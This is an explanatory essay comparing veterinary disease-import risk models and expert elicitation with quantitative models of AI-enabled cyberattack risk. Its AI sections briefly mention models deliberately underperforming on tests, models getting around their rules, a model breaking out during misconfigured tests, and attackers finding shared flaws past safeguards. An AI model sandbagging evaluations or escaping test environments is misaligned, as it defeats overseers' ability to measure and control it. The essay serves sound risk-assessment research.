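Only nine studies included exposure, and fewer dealt with consequences. Most stopped at entry, the stage at which the beef in the invented example looked dangerous. Stopping there may be acceptable for live animals, which 20 of the studies covered, because an infected cow that enters a country will usually meet other cattle, but it is harder to defend for animal products.

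Most of the studies also followed the legal trade, for which records exist. Five considered smuggled or undocumented animals and products. In southern Bahia, Avila and colleagues estimated that illegal movements accounted for about 90% of the risk, because nobody tests those animals. They had to estimate the number of illegal purchases from 36 questionnaires, so most of their risk estimate depends on some of their weakest data. Excluding the illegal trade would have made the estimate more certain, but it would have covered only a small part of the risk.

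The assumptions listed in the review show where analysts lacked data. They had to assume how common a disease was in other countries, how many infected animals show no symptoms, how well quarantine works and how strict hygiene is on the farms of origin. Some used figures from another region or period. Others assumed that two regions have similar trade patterns, or guessed how long an insect carrying a virus survives when carried by the wind. Twelve studies used expert opinion for some of their inputs. Most of these gaps concern the exporting country and steps that nobody observes, while the number of animals and the sensitivity of the test are often fairly well known.

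### Seven tools and one virus

Giving several models the same question can show how much the choice of model matters. *Cross-Validation of Generic Risk Assessment Tools for Animal Disease Incursion* (De Vos, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) did this with seven tools from four European countries. The tools are generic, meaning each can assess many diseases. Two are quantitative, four produce scores partly based on categories, and one gives its answer in words.

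Each team assessed how likely African swine fever, a viral disease that kills up to 100% of infected pigs, was to reach the Netherlands and Finland in 2017. The Netherlands imported 1.9 million live pigs that year and Finland only 300, but Finland was closer to the outbreaks. De Vos and colleagues also invented two scenarios in which the virus had reached Germany. In one, ten infected wild boar were found dead about 50 km from the Dutch border. In the other, there was also an outbreak on a nearby pig farm. All the teams took their outbreak and trade data from the same international databases and shared other inputs where they could, so that differences in their results would come mainly from the tools.

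The tools expressed risk in different ways, so their results could not be compared directly. One gave the number of infected animals or kilograms entering per year, another gave the annual probability of a first infection, and a third gave a score from 0 to 60. De Vos and colleagues therefore compared ratios, such as each tool's risk estimate for the Netherlands divided by its estimate for Finland.

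The tools' results largely agreed in direction. For live pigs, all seven tools gave the Netherlands a higher risk than Finland. For wild boar, none of the six tools that covered them gave Finland the lower risk. The results conflicted only for meat and other pig products, where three tools gave the Netherlands the higher risk, two gave equal risks and one gave Finland the higher risk. Once the virus was in Germany, the Netherlands' risk rose in all seven tools, while Finland's changed little or not at all in most.

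Four of the tools estimated the Dutch risk from live pigs at more than ten million times the Finnish risk. The difference in the number of imported pigs accounts for a factor of only about 6,000. Much of the rest probably comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The Finnish risk was very small, and de Vos and colleagues replaced results of exactly zero with one in ten billion so that they could calculate a ratio. The tool that gives its results in words never produced a ratio above ten, because its results never differed by more than one level and de Vos and colleagues counted each level as a factor of ten.

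The tools disagreed partly because they stop at different points along the pathway. SPARE, a British tool that covers only entry, gave Finland the higher risk from pig products. Finland imported a fairly large amount of pork from Estonia, which had the virus, and SPARE counted that meat without estimating the chance that any of it would reach a pig.

Pathway definitions also differed. Some tools included illegal imports and hides under animal products, while others covered only pork for human consumption. NORA, a Finnish tool, ranked travellers as the greatest risk to Finland because its users assumed that Finns often bring home cheap wild boar products from Estonia. The team using another tool left out animal products because it could not tell whether they came from farmed pigs or wild boar. Two tools covered three months instead of a year, and two used worst-case assumptions.

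The comparison makes the tools more credible, as De Vos and colleagues concluded, but only somewhat. The tools all follow the OIE's framework and shared their main data, so any mistake in the databases would affect all of them. The questions were also easy. Anyone with a map and the number of imported pigs could have predicted most of the directions on which the tools agreed. The tools disagreed on animal products, where the answer was less obvious. De Vos and colleagues also compared the results with those of two models built specifically for African swine fever. The two models' results fell well within the range of the seven tools, but that range was so wide that this was not a demanding test.

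### Checking a model against real introductions

A better test would be to compare a model's estimates with what later happened, but this is difficult because the events are rare. Even Foddai and colleagues' two estimates for brucellosis, one introduction in nine years and one in 125, would be hard to tell apart this way. If the higher risk were correct, there would still be about a 32% chance of ten years without an introduction, compared with 92% for the lower one. Ten years without an introduction would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about three to one. It would take roughly 28 such years to favour it by twenty to one, assuming that vets noticed every introduction and the trade stayed the same, but the trade would change over that time.

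Bovine tuberculosis in the Netherlands is a rare case with enough introductions to check a risk tool against. The country has been officially free of the disease since 1999, but imported live animals brought it back 23 times between then and 2013. *Rapid risk assessment tool (RRAT) to prioritize emerging and re-emerging livestock diseases* (De Vos, Petie and colleagues, 2022) uses these introductions to check RRAT, one of the seven tools in the swine fever comparison.

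RRAT covers ten diseases and calculates the risk from live animals, legally traded products and food in air travellers' luggage. For each disease, source country and type of animal or product, it estimates the chance that one unit brings in the disease and causes a first local infection. It then combines these chances with an extended version of the 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ formula. The resulting scores bunch up near 1 when the risk is high, so RRAT also calculates a second score by adding up the expected number of introductions.

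Neither score is a true probability or count, because many of the inputs are stand-ins. For instance, to estimate how likely a product is to infect an animal in contact with it, the developers sorted products into classes and gave "high" a value of 1, "moderate" 0.1, "low" 0.01 and "very low" 0.001.

RRAT gave live animals a score close to 1 for bovine tuberculosis, which is consistent with the 23 introductions. But that score would be equally consistent with 2,000 introductions, and the scores were for 2016 to 2018, after the introductions took place. The countries that RRAT ranked as the most dangerous sources were largely the same as in an earlier study led by the same researcher, but that study was also based on modelling.

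The other evidence is similar. In 2016, RRAT gave a very high score to equine infectious anaemia, a viral disease of horses. The Netherlands found its first case in 2017, though nobody knows when that horse was infected. The score for African swine fever in animal products rose steeply in 2018, but the disease had not reached the Netherlands by June 2022. These observations are compatible with RRAT, but it is hard to say what would have contradicted it.

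Vets may not notice when a disease is introduced. *Risk-based testing of imported animals* (De Vos, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) modelled Dutch cattle imports and put the annual probability of importing at least one animal with bovine tuberculosis at 1, meaning that infected cattle arrive every year. Vets had detected only a few in 15 years. The model may overestimate the number, or the disease may go undetected, which is plausible because it develops slowly and often shows no clear signs. Only much wider testing of imported cattle could show which explanation is right.

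Import models have therefore passed some consistency checks, and experts have reviewed their results for plausibility, but hardly anyone has tested their absolute numbers. Their rankings would be easier to test. Researchers could collect the yearly scores for many diseases and countries and check whether most actual introductions had high scores. One British tool covers 34 diseases and has been in use since 2011, so a good deal of the data may already exist.

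### What a ranking can support

Rankings are more robust than absolute numbers because many errors cancel out. If a model overstates every country's risk tenfold, the order of the countries stays the same. In RRAT, changing the values for the risk classes raised some scores but hardly affected the order of the diseases or source countries.

The errors do not cancel out when they affect some countries more than others. Two European databases disagree on how many live animals the Netherlands imports, and switching from one to the other raised RRAT's overall score for live animals tenfold and changed the rankings considerably. Assuming more disease in countries that report nothing changed the rankings for travellers' food a good deal. The rankings also changed more from one year to the next than under most of these changes in assumptions, so even a good ranking needs regular updates.

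Averages can also distort a ranking. African swine fever reached China in August 2018, and the Netherlands imports large volumes of Chinese pork products, so RRAT's developers expected China to rank high. It didn't, because RRAT divides the reported cases by the number of pigs in the country, and China has about 430 million, so the resulting rate was very low. This is the thousand-cattle problem on a national scale, since the danger depends on whether the pork came from the affected areas.

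Ranking groups of imported cattle by how likely they are to be infected helps an official with a fixed budget decide which to test, even without knowing how many infected cattle arrive in total. In the Dutch tuberculosis model, testing a random 8% of imported cattle would find 6.9% of the infected ones, while using the same number of tests on the groups most likely to be infected would find 77%.

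De Vos and colleagues found that most of the infected animals were calves, but that finding an infected calf cost more than the outbreak it might have prevented, so the cheapest plan would test breeding and production cattle instead. That conclusion depends on absolute numbers. If infection among calves were several times more common than the model assumes, each infected calf would cost less to find, and testing calves might be worth the cost. A country deciding whether to admit beef at all also needs an absolute number, because the safest of five exporters may still be too dangerous.

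## Pathway models of harm from AI

Pathway models of harm from AI are much newer than those for livestock. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps from a harmful scenario to an estimate of yearly damage. (Malcolm Murray of SaferAI is not the Canadian veterinary analyst.) Most of the techniques come from nuclear power, finance and other industries, and a veterinary analyst would recognise nearly all of them.

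The method is meant to cover all four risks in the European code of practice, but SaferAI has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

### From a scenario to a sum of money

First, the analysts choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' categories allow 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones and keep those that have happened before or in which AI seems likely to help the attacker most.

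The second step is to split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected yearly damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups make 20 attempts each in a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $20 million a year.

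The chance of success is calculated from a chain of conditional probabilities, as in a scenario tree. An attacker may have two methods for the same step, one with a 30% chance of working and the other with a 20% chance. If the attacker can try both and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is 30% for an attacker who picks the better method.

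In the third step, the analysts estimate what the risk would be if attackers got no real help from AI. They use records of past incidents and ask a specialist to review the numbers. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but only one expert was tested, and a falsified number may be easier to spot than an honest mistake.

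The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that give evidence about the four factors. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because these are cheap and work for many models. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested.

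Fifth, experts estimate the uplift, which is how much AI increases attackers' chances of causing harm. They assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to get a curve that links benchmark scores to each factor. An analyst can then assess a new model from its scores alone.

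Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run uses one randomly chosen expert's answers for all the factors, so one expert's high estimates stay together. This preserves some of the dependence between inputs that import models often ignore.

Moderate changes in the factors can multiply into a large change in risk. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, the number of attempts each makes by 25%, the chance of success from 5% to 7%, and the damage from each success by 10%. Expected damage then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.4 × 1.1 = 2.31, from $20 million to about $46 million, though no factor rose by more than 40%.

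These figures compare a world with AI to one without it, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the marginal risk. If attackers can already do $46 million of damage a year with open-weight models, and the new model would raise this to $60 million, the release adds $14 million a year, rather than the $40 million obtained by comparing with a world without AI. SaferAI's curves can provide the marginal figure if the analyst uses what is already available as the baseline.

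### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from amateurs redirecting a company's payments through phishing (deceptive emails) to a state's best hackers stealing weapons designs. The others involve data theft, attacks on power companies, and ransomware, where criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.

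Barrett and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Many of the others used multiple-choice questions, which provide little evidence about real attacks. Neither chosen benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, even though several scenarios depend on it.

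Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Language models prompted to act as experts made the estimates for the other eight scenarios. By these estimates, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and reduced it for state espionage and ransomware against large companies.

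There is reason to doubt the two reductions. The language models' stated explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, which alone can lower the average. For quantities such as damage, the simulation calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For example, if the baseline damage per attack is most likely $10 million, with a range of $5 million to $100 million, the average is about $24 million. If the language model estimates $12 million with a range of $8 million to $16 million, the average falls to $12 million, even though the most likely value went up.

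Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Because the factors multiply, they used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. In the invented example above, the higher chance of success accounts for 40% of the increase, the extra attempts for 27%, the extra attackers for 22% and the extra damage for 11%. In the real results, the largest contributor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A defender could use this breakdown to decide whether to make attacks harder or limit the damage, but for eight of the scenarios the breakdown depends entirely on the language models' estimates.

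Those estimates may be far too low. Human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher, sometimes more than ten times as high. But the human estimates may be wrong too. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions without more validation.

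These models should at least be easier to check against events than import models are, because ransomware attacks are frequent. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no change, the model needs review. A prediction that seems to come true will be harder to confirm, because AI models and attackers' habits change at the same time. The records are also incomplete, since victims often don't disclose attacks and attackers rarely publish their failures.

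### The missing entry assessment

SaferAI's terms correspond fairly well to the veterinary ones.

| Import risk analysis | SaferAI's cyber models |
|---|---|
| Hazard | What the AI model can do, as measured by benchmarks |
| Entry assessment | Chance that attackers get full use of those abilities (assumed to be 100%) |
| Exposure assessment | Number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success |
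| Consequence assessment | Damage per successful attack |
| Risk estimation | Expected yearly damage, with a range |

The main difference is that the cyber study leaves out the entry assessment. Barrett and colleagues assumed that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of even the best models, and suggested adding a factor for safeguards as they improve. This was defensible in 2025, but Fasano and colleagues' tests of GLM-5.3 and Claude showed that safeguards now differ too much between models to ignore. SaferAI's method would assign the same risk to two AI models with the same benchmark scores, even if one was much better protected.

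The omission matters most for release decisions, because a developer needs to know whether its own safeguards are good enough. It controls those, but not how many criminals there are or how well small companies protect themselves.

If one harmful attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards, the analyst accounts for the safeguards by multiplying the risk by 0.01. This gives the right average, but it doesn't show whether the failures happen one at a time or all at once.

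### One flaw in every copy

Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so a trick that gets past the safeguards in one conversation will probably work in others, much as a faulty batch of test fluid misses every infected animal in a shipment.

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts with a model each year. In one case, the safeguards miss each attempt with an independent probability of 1 in 10,000. In the other, there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a shared flaw that lets 1% of the attempts through, and otherwise the safeguards stop every attempt. Both cases have an expected one failure a year, since 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 and 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, with independent misses, but only about 1% with the shared flaw, which lets about 100 attempts through in a year when somebody finds it.

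Which case is worse depends on the harm. If a single success could start a pandemic, independent misses are far more dangerous, because they create a 63% chance of disaster each year rather than 1%. If the harm is ransomware, a hundred attacks in the same week may do more damage than a hundred spread over a century, because a limited number of people can help victims recover.

SaferAI's simulation could easily miss this difference. Its random draws represent the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, not how much the outcome varies from year to year. If an expert gave the average miss rate in both cases, the simulation would produce the same expected damage. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that extreme outcomes need separate modelling, and that a decision-maker may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

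A good safety record is weaker evidence of safety when failures have a shared cause, as with clean shipments from single herds. The chance of ten years without a failure is 90% with the shared flaw, but only about 1 in 22,000 if misses are independent.

Testing before release has the same weakness. If the independent miss rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be only a 5% chance that 30,000 test attacks all fail, so 30,000 failures are good evidence that the rate is lower, but only for the tricks the testers tried. Repeating those tricks another 30,000 times would reveal almost nothing about a trick nobody has thought of yet, so the effort is better spent on new kinds of attack.

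An analyst can build a shared flaw into the model. SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which others. The analyst could add a node for whether anybody has found a general way round the safeguards, and make each attempt's chance of success depend on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also describes copulas, functions that link several distributions so that, for example, high values tend to occur together. Both approaches require an estimate of how likely the shared flaw is or how strong the link is. Vets know roughly how often a whole herd is infected, but AI risk analysts have hardly any records on which to base such an estimate.

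Tests of the AI model can also be a shared cause of error. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will the risk estimates in all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of this to have more influence than any other input once somebody includes it.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike viruses, change their methods when a safeguard blocks them. Suppose that attackers make 900 attempts a year by a method that works 10% of the time and 100 by a method that works 8% of the time, which gives 98 successes. A new safeguard then cuts the success rate of the first method to 1%. An analyst who assumed that attackers would not switch methods would expect successes to fall to 17, an 83% reduction. If they all switch to the second method, successes fall only to 80, an 18% reduction.

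Veterinary analysts face a milder version of this when stricter testing makes smuggling more attractive. In AI it affects almost every safeguard. Within a single scenario, SaferAI can account for it by assuming attackers choose their best option. But the nine scenarios are separate, so a criminal group that gives up on ransomware doesn't reappear in the data-theft scenario. The networks also leave out the small probability that analysts often add for routes they haven't thought of.

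Attackers also learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first 100 attempts fail will design the next one differently. If each of 100 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If learning raises that 1% steadily to 5% by the last attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

Defenders also respond, but Barrett and colleagues held defences constant, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true when the target is a small company with no security staff, but it fits less well with defenders who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Ignoring improvements in defence makes the damage estimates too high. However, the model also doesn't directly link an attack's profitability to the number of people who attempt it, which could make the estimates too low. It is unclear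 which error is larger.

Criminals also change their methods. Barrett and colleagues mention a ransomware group that was known for both locking and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. A damage estimate based on the old method would include recovery costs that victims of theft alone don't have.

New kinds of attack are especially difficult to estimate because there are no past cases. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a certain type of industrial plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. The experts would have to estimate the new number directly. An importer faces a similar problem with a product it has never imported, but it can usually find out how common the disease is in the exporting country.

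### Estimates that expire

An import risk assessment may stay useful for years if the exporter's disease situation and the volume of trade don't change much, but an estimate of AI risk may go out of date sooner. In the cyber study, the state of the art was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and an OpenAI system based on o3 on the other. Within a year, Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Experts can need up to a month of part-time work to estimate a single scenario.

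SaferAI's curves are designed for this problem, since an analyst can look up a new model's score without asking the experts again. But the curves stop at the hardest benchmark tasks that the experts considered. Once models solve all of these, the method cannot be used to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Astra is probably near or past that point.

The curves also assume that a model which solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which isn't true of real models. Barrett and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and the o3 system had solved those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To place the system on the curve, they added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. If one of the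 harder tasks resembles a step that attackers usually fail at, the method could underestimate the risk considerably.

Developers could adapt by giving every AI assessment an expiry condition. A developer could state the highest scores for which its estimate is valid, and repeat the assessment when a model exceeds them or when testers find a new way past the safeguards. Import officials similarly suspend trade after an outbreak in the exporting country. An AI assessment, though, might expire several times a year.

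### One question or fifty

Each expert in the ransomware study had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and give a range and a rationale for each estimate. It would be much quicker to show the experts a finished AI model, tell them everything known about it and ask how much damage it will cause in a year.

The direct question lets experts consider all the information about a model, while the curves use only two benchmark scores. It also lets them allow for things that the four factors leave out. Attacks may multiply if they are very profitable, companies may spend more on security once losses mount, and governments may step in if the damage gets bad enough. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one step in an attack would.

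Murray and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that an expert can often judge whether a given attacker would get into a given network without listing every way in. An analyst who splits the question into specific methods will miss some real ones. Experts may also imagine different methods when they answer the narrower questions, so the combined result may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

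Agreement on the individual steps can also be misleading. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model's structure or something it leaves out. The analysts chose that structure, so readers who see only the final number may miss what the experts would dispute most.

It also helps to break the question into narrower ones, which are easier to think about and which experts are more likely to interpret the same way. Two experts who estimate total damage at $10 million and $500 million may disagree about AI, or one may be thinking of small companies and the other of power grids. Studies of expert judgement from the 1980s and 1990s also tended to favour breaking questions into parts, though it is unclear whether their results carry over to AI. Finally, a defender can't use a single total to decide which step to make harder, nor can a developer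 use it to decide which safeguard would help most.

When an expert's estimates are multiplied together, their errors can compound or partly cancel. If the expert overestimates each of ten factors by 20%, the product is about six times too high. If the errors are the same size but in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of less than two. Splitting the question into factors therefore works well for experts whose errors are unrelated, but badly for those who are consistently too worried or too relaxed about AI.

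Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of the two approaches on AI risk. For a decision on whether to release an AI model, the direct estimate should probably carry more weight for now, because the cyber risk models omit safeguards, changing defences and the attackers' response to profit. The detailed risk model is more useful for choosing safeguards. It would make sense to collect both, preferably with the direct estimate first so that the experts don't anchor on the calculated one. If the risk model gives $50 million and the experts say $200 million, the experts can then explain the difference, which will often come from a pathway that the model should have included.

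Import analysts could run the same test. A scenario tree for beef also leaves out things an experienced vet might consider, such as a neighbouring country's reputation for hiding outbreaks. But the decomposition is safer for beef than for cybercrime, because the steps in the tree are mostly physical and the virus will go through them in much the same way next year.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

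None of these estimates is reliable enough to be the only safeguard against releasing a dangerous model. Touzet and colleagues reviewed how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk models, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements, which a system has to meet however unlikely the problem is. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A nuclear plant must be able to prevent core damage after a major coolant pipe breaks, even if one of its safety systems fails at the same time.

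Fixed requirements cover only the accidents that somebody has listed. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant arose from a combination of equipment failures and human errors that this kind of analysis had struggled to foresee, and the industry relied more on probabilistic models afterwards. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them, so none of SaferAI's figures would qualify under its rules.

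Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both approaches, and that for some harms the probability "must be zero". They explain why developers can't guarantee this today. Engineers design a reactor from known physical principles, but an AI model's behaviour emerges from training, and its developers understand little of how it works inside. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, models sometimes get around the rules they are given, and a test cannot safely reproduce a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

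Requiring a probability of zero is stricter than the standards in the industries they reviewed. The take-off rule guarantees that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, but aircraft still crash. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing, which is extremely strict but still above zero, at one in a billion flight hours.

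Developers can adopt fixed requirements before models are provably safe, because many useful ones concern the equipment and people around a model. For example, a developer could require someone outside the test team to confirm, before any hacking test, that the machines have no internet connection. This pass/fail check doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the danger. It would probably have prevented Claude's four break-ins during misconfigured tests, but it would do nothing about a model that is allowed online.

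Import rules combine the two approaches, since a country can adopt the Code's recommended measures instead of assessing the risk itself. The rule about maturing beef works because vets understand why maturing inactivates the virus, and an inspector can check the meat's acidity with a meter. Developers can't yet explain or measure an AI model's refusal to help with an attack nearly as well, so they still depend on tests and estimates for the model itself.

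## Estimates from experts when data are missing

Tests and records leave gaps in every pathway, and analysts usually fill them by asking experts. *Quantitative risk assessment for infectious disease introduction in animal populations* includes twelve import assessments that used expert opinion. Those that reported panel size had between 2 and 14 experts. Five of the twelve used questionnaires, and six turned the experts' answers into Pert distributions.

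AI developers have larger gaps in their data than veterinary risk analysts do. They can copy the veterinary procedures for questioning experts, but checking the experts' answers will be at least as hard.

### From three numbers to a distribution

Suppose an analyst needs to know what share of infected cattle quarantine fails to catch, and a vet estimates that it is at least 1% (a), most likely 5% (m) and at most 30% (b). The Pert distribution for this estimate is a beta distribution (a flexible curve between two limits) stretched to run from a to b. Its shape parameters are α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a), here about 1.55 and 4.45. The average, calculated with the same formula as in SaferAI's simulation, is 8.5%, well above the vet's most likely value.

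The curve gives the share only about a 2% chance of being above 20%, and about a 0.1% chance of being above 25%. This is reasonable if the vet thinks that anything over 30% is impossible. But people asked for a highest value often mean one they would be surprised to see exceeded. If the vet is only 80% sure that the share lies between 1% and 30%, there might be a 10% chance that it is above 30%, which the Pert distribution rules out. An analyst therefore has to ask experts what they mean by "highest" before putting their answers into a simulation.

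### How the IDEA protocol works

Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting such numbers, and IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is one of the best-documented versions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds and allowing two to six weeks for up to 30 questions, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

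The experts first investigate the questions without talking to each other, though they may consult any source and anyone outside the group. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until after this round, because people tend to anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one. SaferAI's ransomware panel, by contrast, had baseline values from the start.

For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, so that they think about why the value might be extreme before settling on a middle one. They then state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within their range. They skip this last step when estimating the probability of a single event, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

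To rescale the ranges to a common confidence level, the analyst divides the desired confidence by the stated confidence and multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by the result. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 5% and a range of 1% to 17% with 60% confidence, the analyst gets a 90% range by multiplying the distances by 90/60 = 1.5. The upper end becomes 5 + 12 × 1.5 = 23%, and the lower end becomes 5 − 4 × 1.5 = −1%, which the analyst raises to zero. Experts are asked for a confidence level, even though the analyst then replaces it, because an earlier study found that people were less overconfident when they had to choose the level themselves.

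In the discussion, everyone sees all the estimates under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The experts share evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they do not need to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, which was much closer to the true figure of 0.14 but still more than twice as high. Taking the median in the first round would also have dealt with the outlier.

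IDEA began in Australian biosecurity. Hemming and colleagues trace it to government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *Expert judgement*, from the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis (CEBRA) at the University of Melbourne, describes how the centre combined several ways of questioning experts into one procedure. The anonymous rounds, though, come from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, and the whole protocol was first tested in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011.

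AI researchers have already used IDEA. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* applied it with 33 participants from eight countries to identify issues where AI, national security and human enhancement meet. The participants scored issues for attention and did not estimate the chance of harm, so the study used IDEA's rounds and discussion but didn't need its ranges.

### Averages and like-minded experts

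IDEA usually combines answers by averaging the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. This can produce a range that none of the experts believes. If one vet puts the share missed by quarantine at 1% to 3%, with a best guess of 2%, and another puts it at 25% to 35%, with a best guess of 30%, the combined estimate is 16%, with a range of 13% to 19%.

The alternative is to average the distributions, which here gives a 50% chance that the share is around 2% and a 50% chance that it is around 30%. The mean is still about 16%, but an official can see that the true risk may be nearly twice that. SaferAI's simulation averages the distributions by drawing one expert at random for each run. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that, in data from 73 elicitation studies, averaging the values performed worse than averaging the distributions. They keep the simpler method for now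 because it is quick and participants understand it. Averaging the distributions seems the better choice when the high end of the range matters most, as with a dangerous AI model.

Adding experts improves an average only as far as their errors differ. If all the errors are of similar size and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of k experts is as accurate as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 experts are equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones. The 272 experts invited to rate the MIT repository's categories would be equivalent to about 3.3, which is also roughly the limit for a panel of any size (1/0.3). If the correlation fell to 0.1, the 16 experts would be equivalent to 6.4. This is probably why Hemming and colleagues expect only small gains beyond 6 to 12 people and urge coordinators to pursue participants who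 make the group more diverse.

### Four diseases in five years

On 15 March 2021, CEBRA asked 16 people how likely four animal diseases were to reach Australia within five years. Each person privately gave optimistic, pessimistic and most likely estimates before and after a two-hour discussion. The pooled estimates, as Sheep Central reported them, were 21% for African swine fever, 13% for African horse sickness, 9% for foot-and-mouth disease and 8% for lumpy skin disease, a viral disease that biting insects spread among cattle and buffalo. The estimated chance that at least one of the four would arrive was 42%.

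The 42% figure assumes that the four diseases arrive independently, so that the chance of none arriving is 0.79 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92, or about 58%. They probably don't, since smuggled meat can carry both foot-and-mouth disease and African swine fever, and a lapse in border screening would let in more of each. If the other three diseases came only when African swine fever did, the chance of at least one arriving would be 21%. If no two could arrive in the same five years, it would be 51%. For the same four estimates, more shared causes mean a lower chance of any outbreak but a higher chance of having to fight two at once.

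The estimates for each disease were also imprecise. The widest of the four ranges ran from 5% to 39%, and the organisers warned that the group was not diverse and had worked quickly. The head of Sheep Producers Australia nevertheless called the 9% estimate for foot-and-mouth disease "worryingly high" and cited the exercise in pressing for better tracing of livestock. An industry body had made those recommendations a year earlier, so the estimate added urgency to an existing proposal.

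CEBRA updated its estimates in 2022, when both lumpy skin disease and foot-and-mouth disease reached Indonesia. The estimate for lumpy skin disease rose from 8% to 28%. The estimate for foot-and-mouth disease rose only from 9% to 11.6%, according to The Area News. The difference makes sense because insects can carry lumpy skin disease across the sea, while foot-and-mouth virus would most likely arrive in undeclared meat, which officials can look for in luggage and post. eFeedLink's *Veterinary official hints strong potential of emergency animal diseases entering Australia* (2023) gives the new combined estimate as 56% by 2027. Treating the diseases as independent again produces that figure if the estimates for African swine fever and African horse sickness stay at 21% and 13%.

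The first five-year period ended in March 2026. According to *Exotic disease risk shadow persists over Australian beef industry* (Condon, 2026), Australia still had neither foot-and-mouth disease nor lumpy skin disease a month later. African swine fever and African horse sickness appear to have stayed out too. This is only weak evidence that the experts overestimated the risk, because their own estimates gave a 58% chance of a quiet five years. If the true risk had been ten times lower, at 4.2%, that chance would have been 96%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by only 1.7 to 1. It would take six quiet periods in a row, or thirty years, to favour it by twenty to one.

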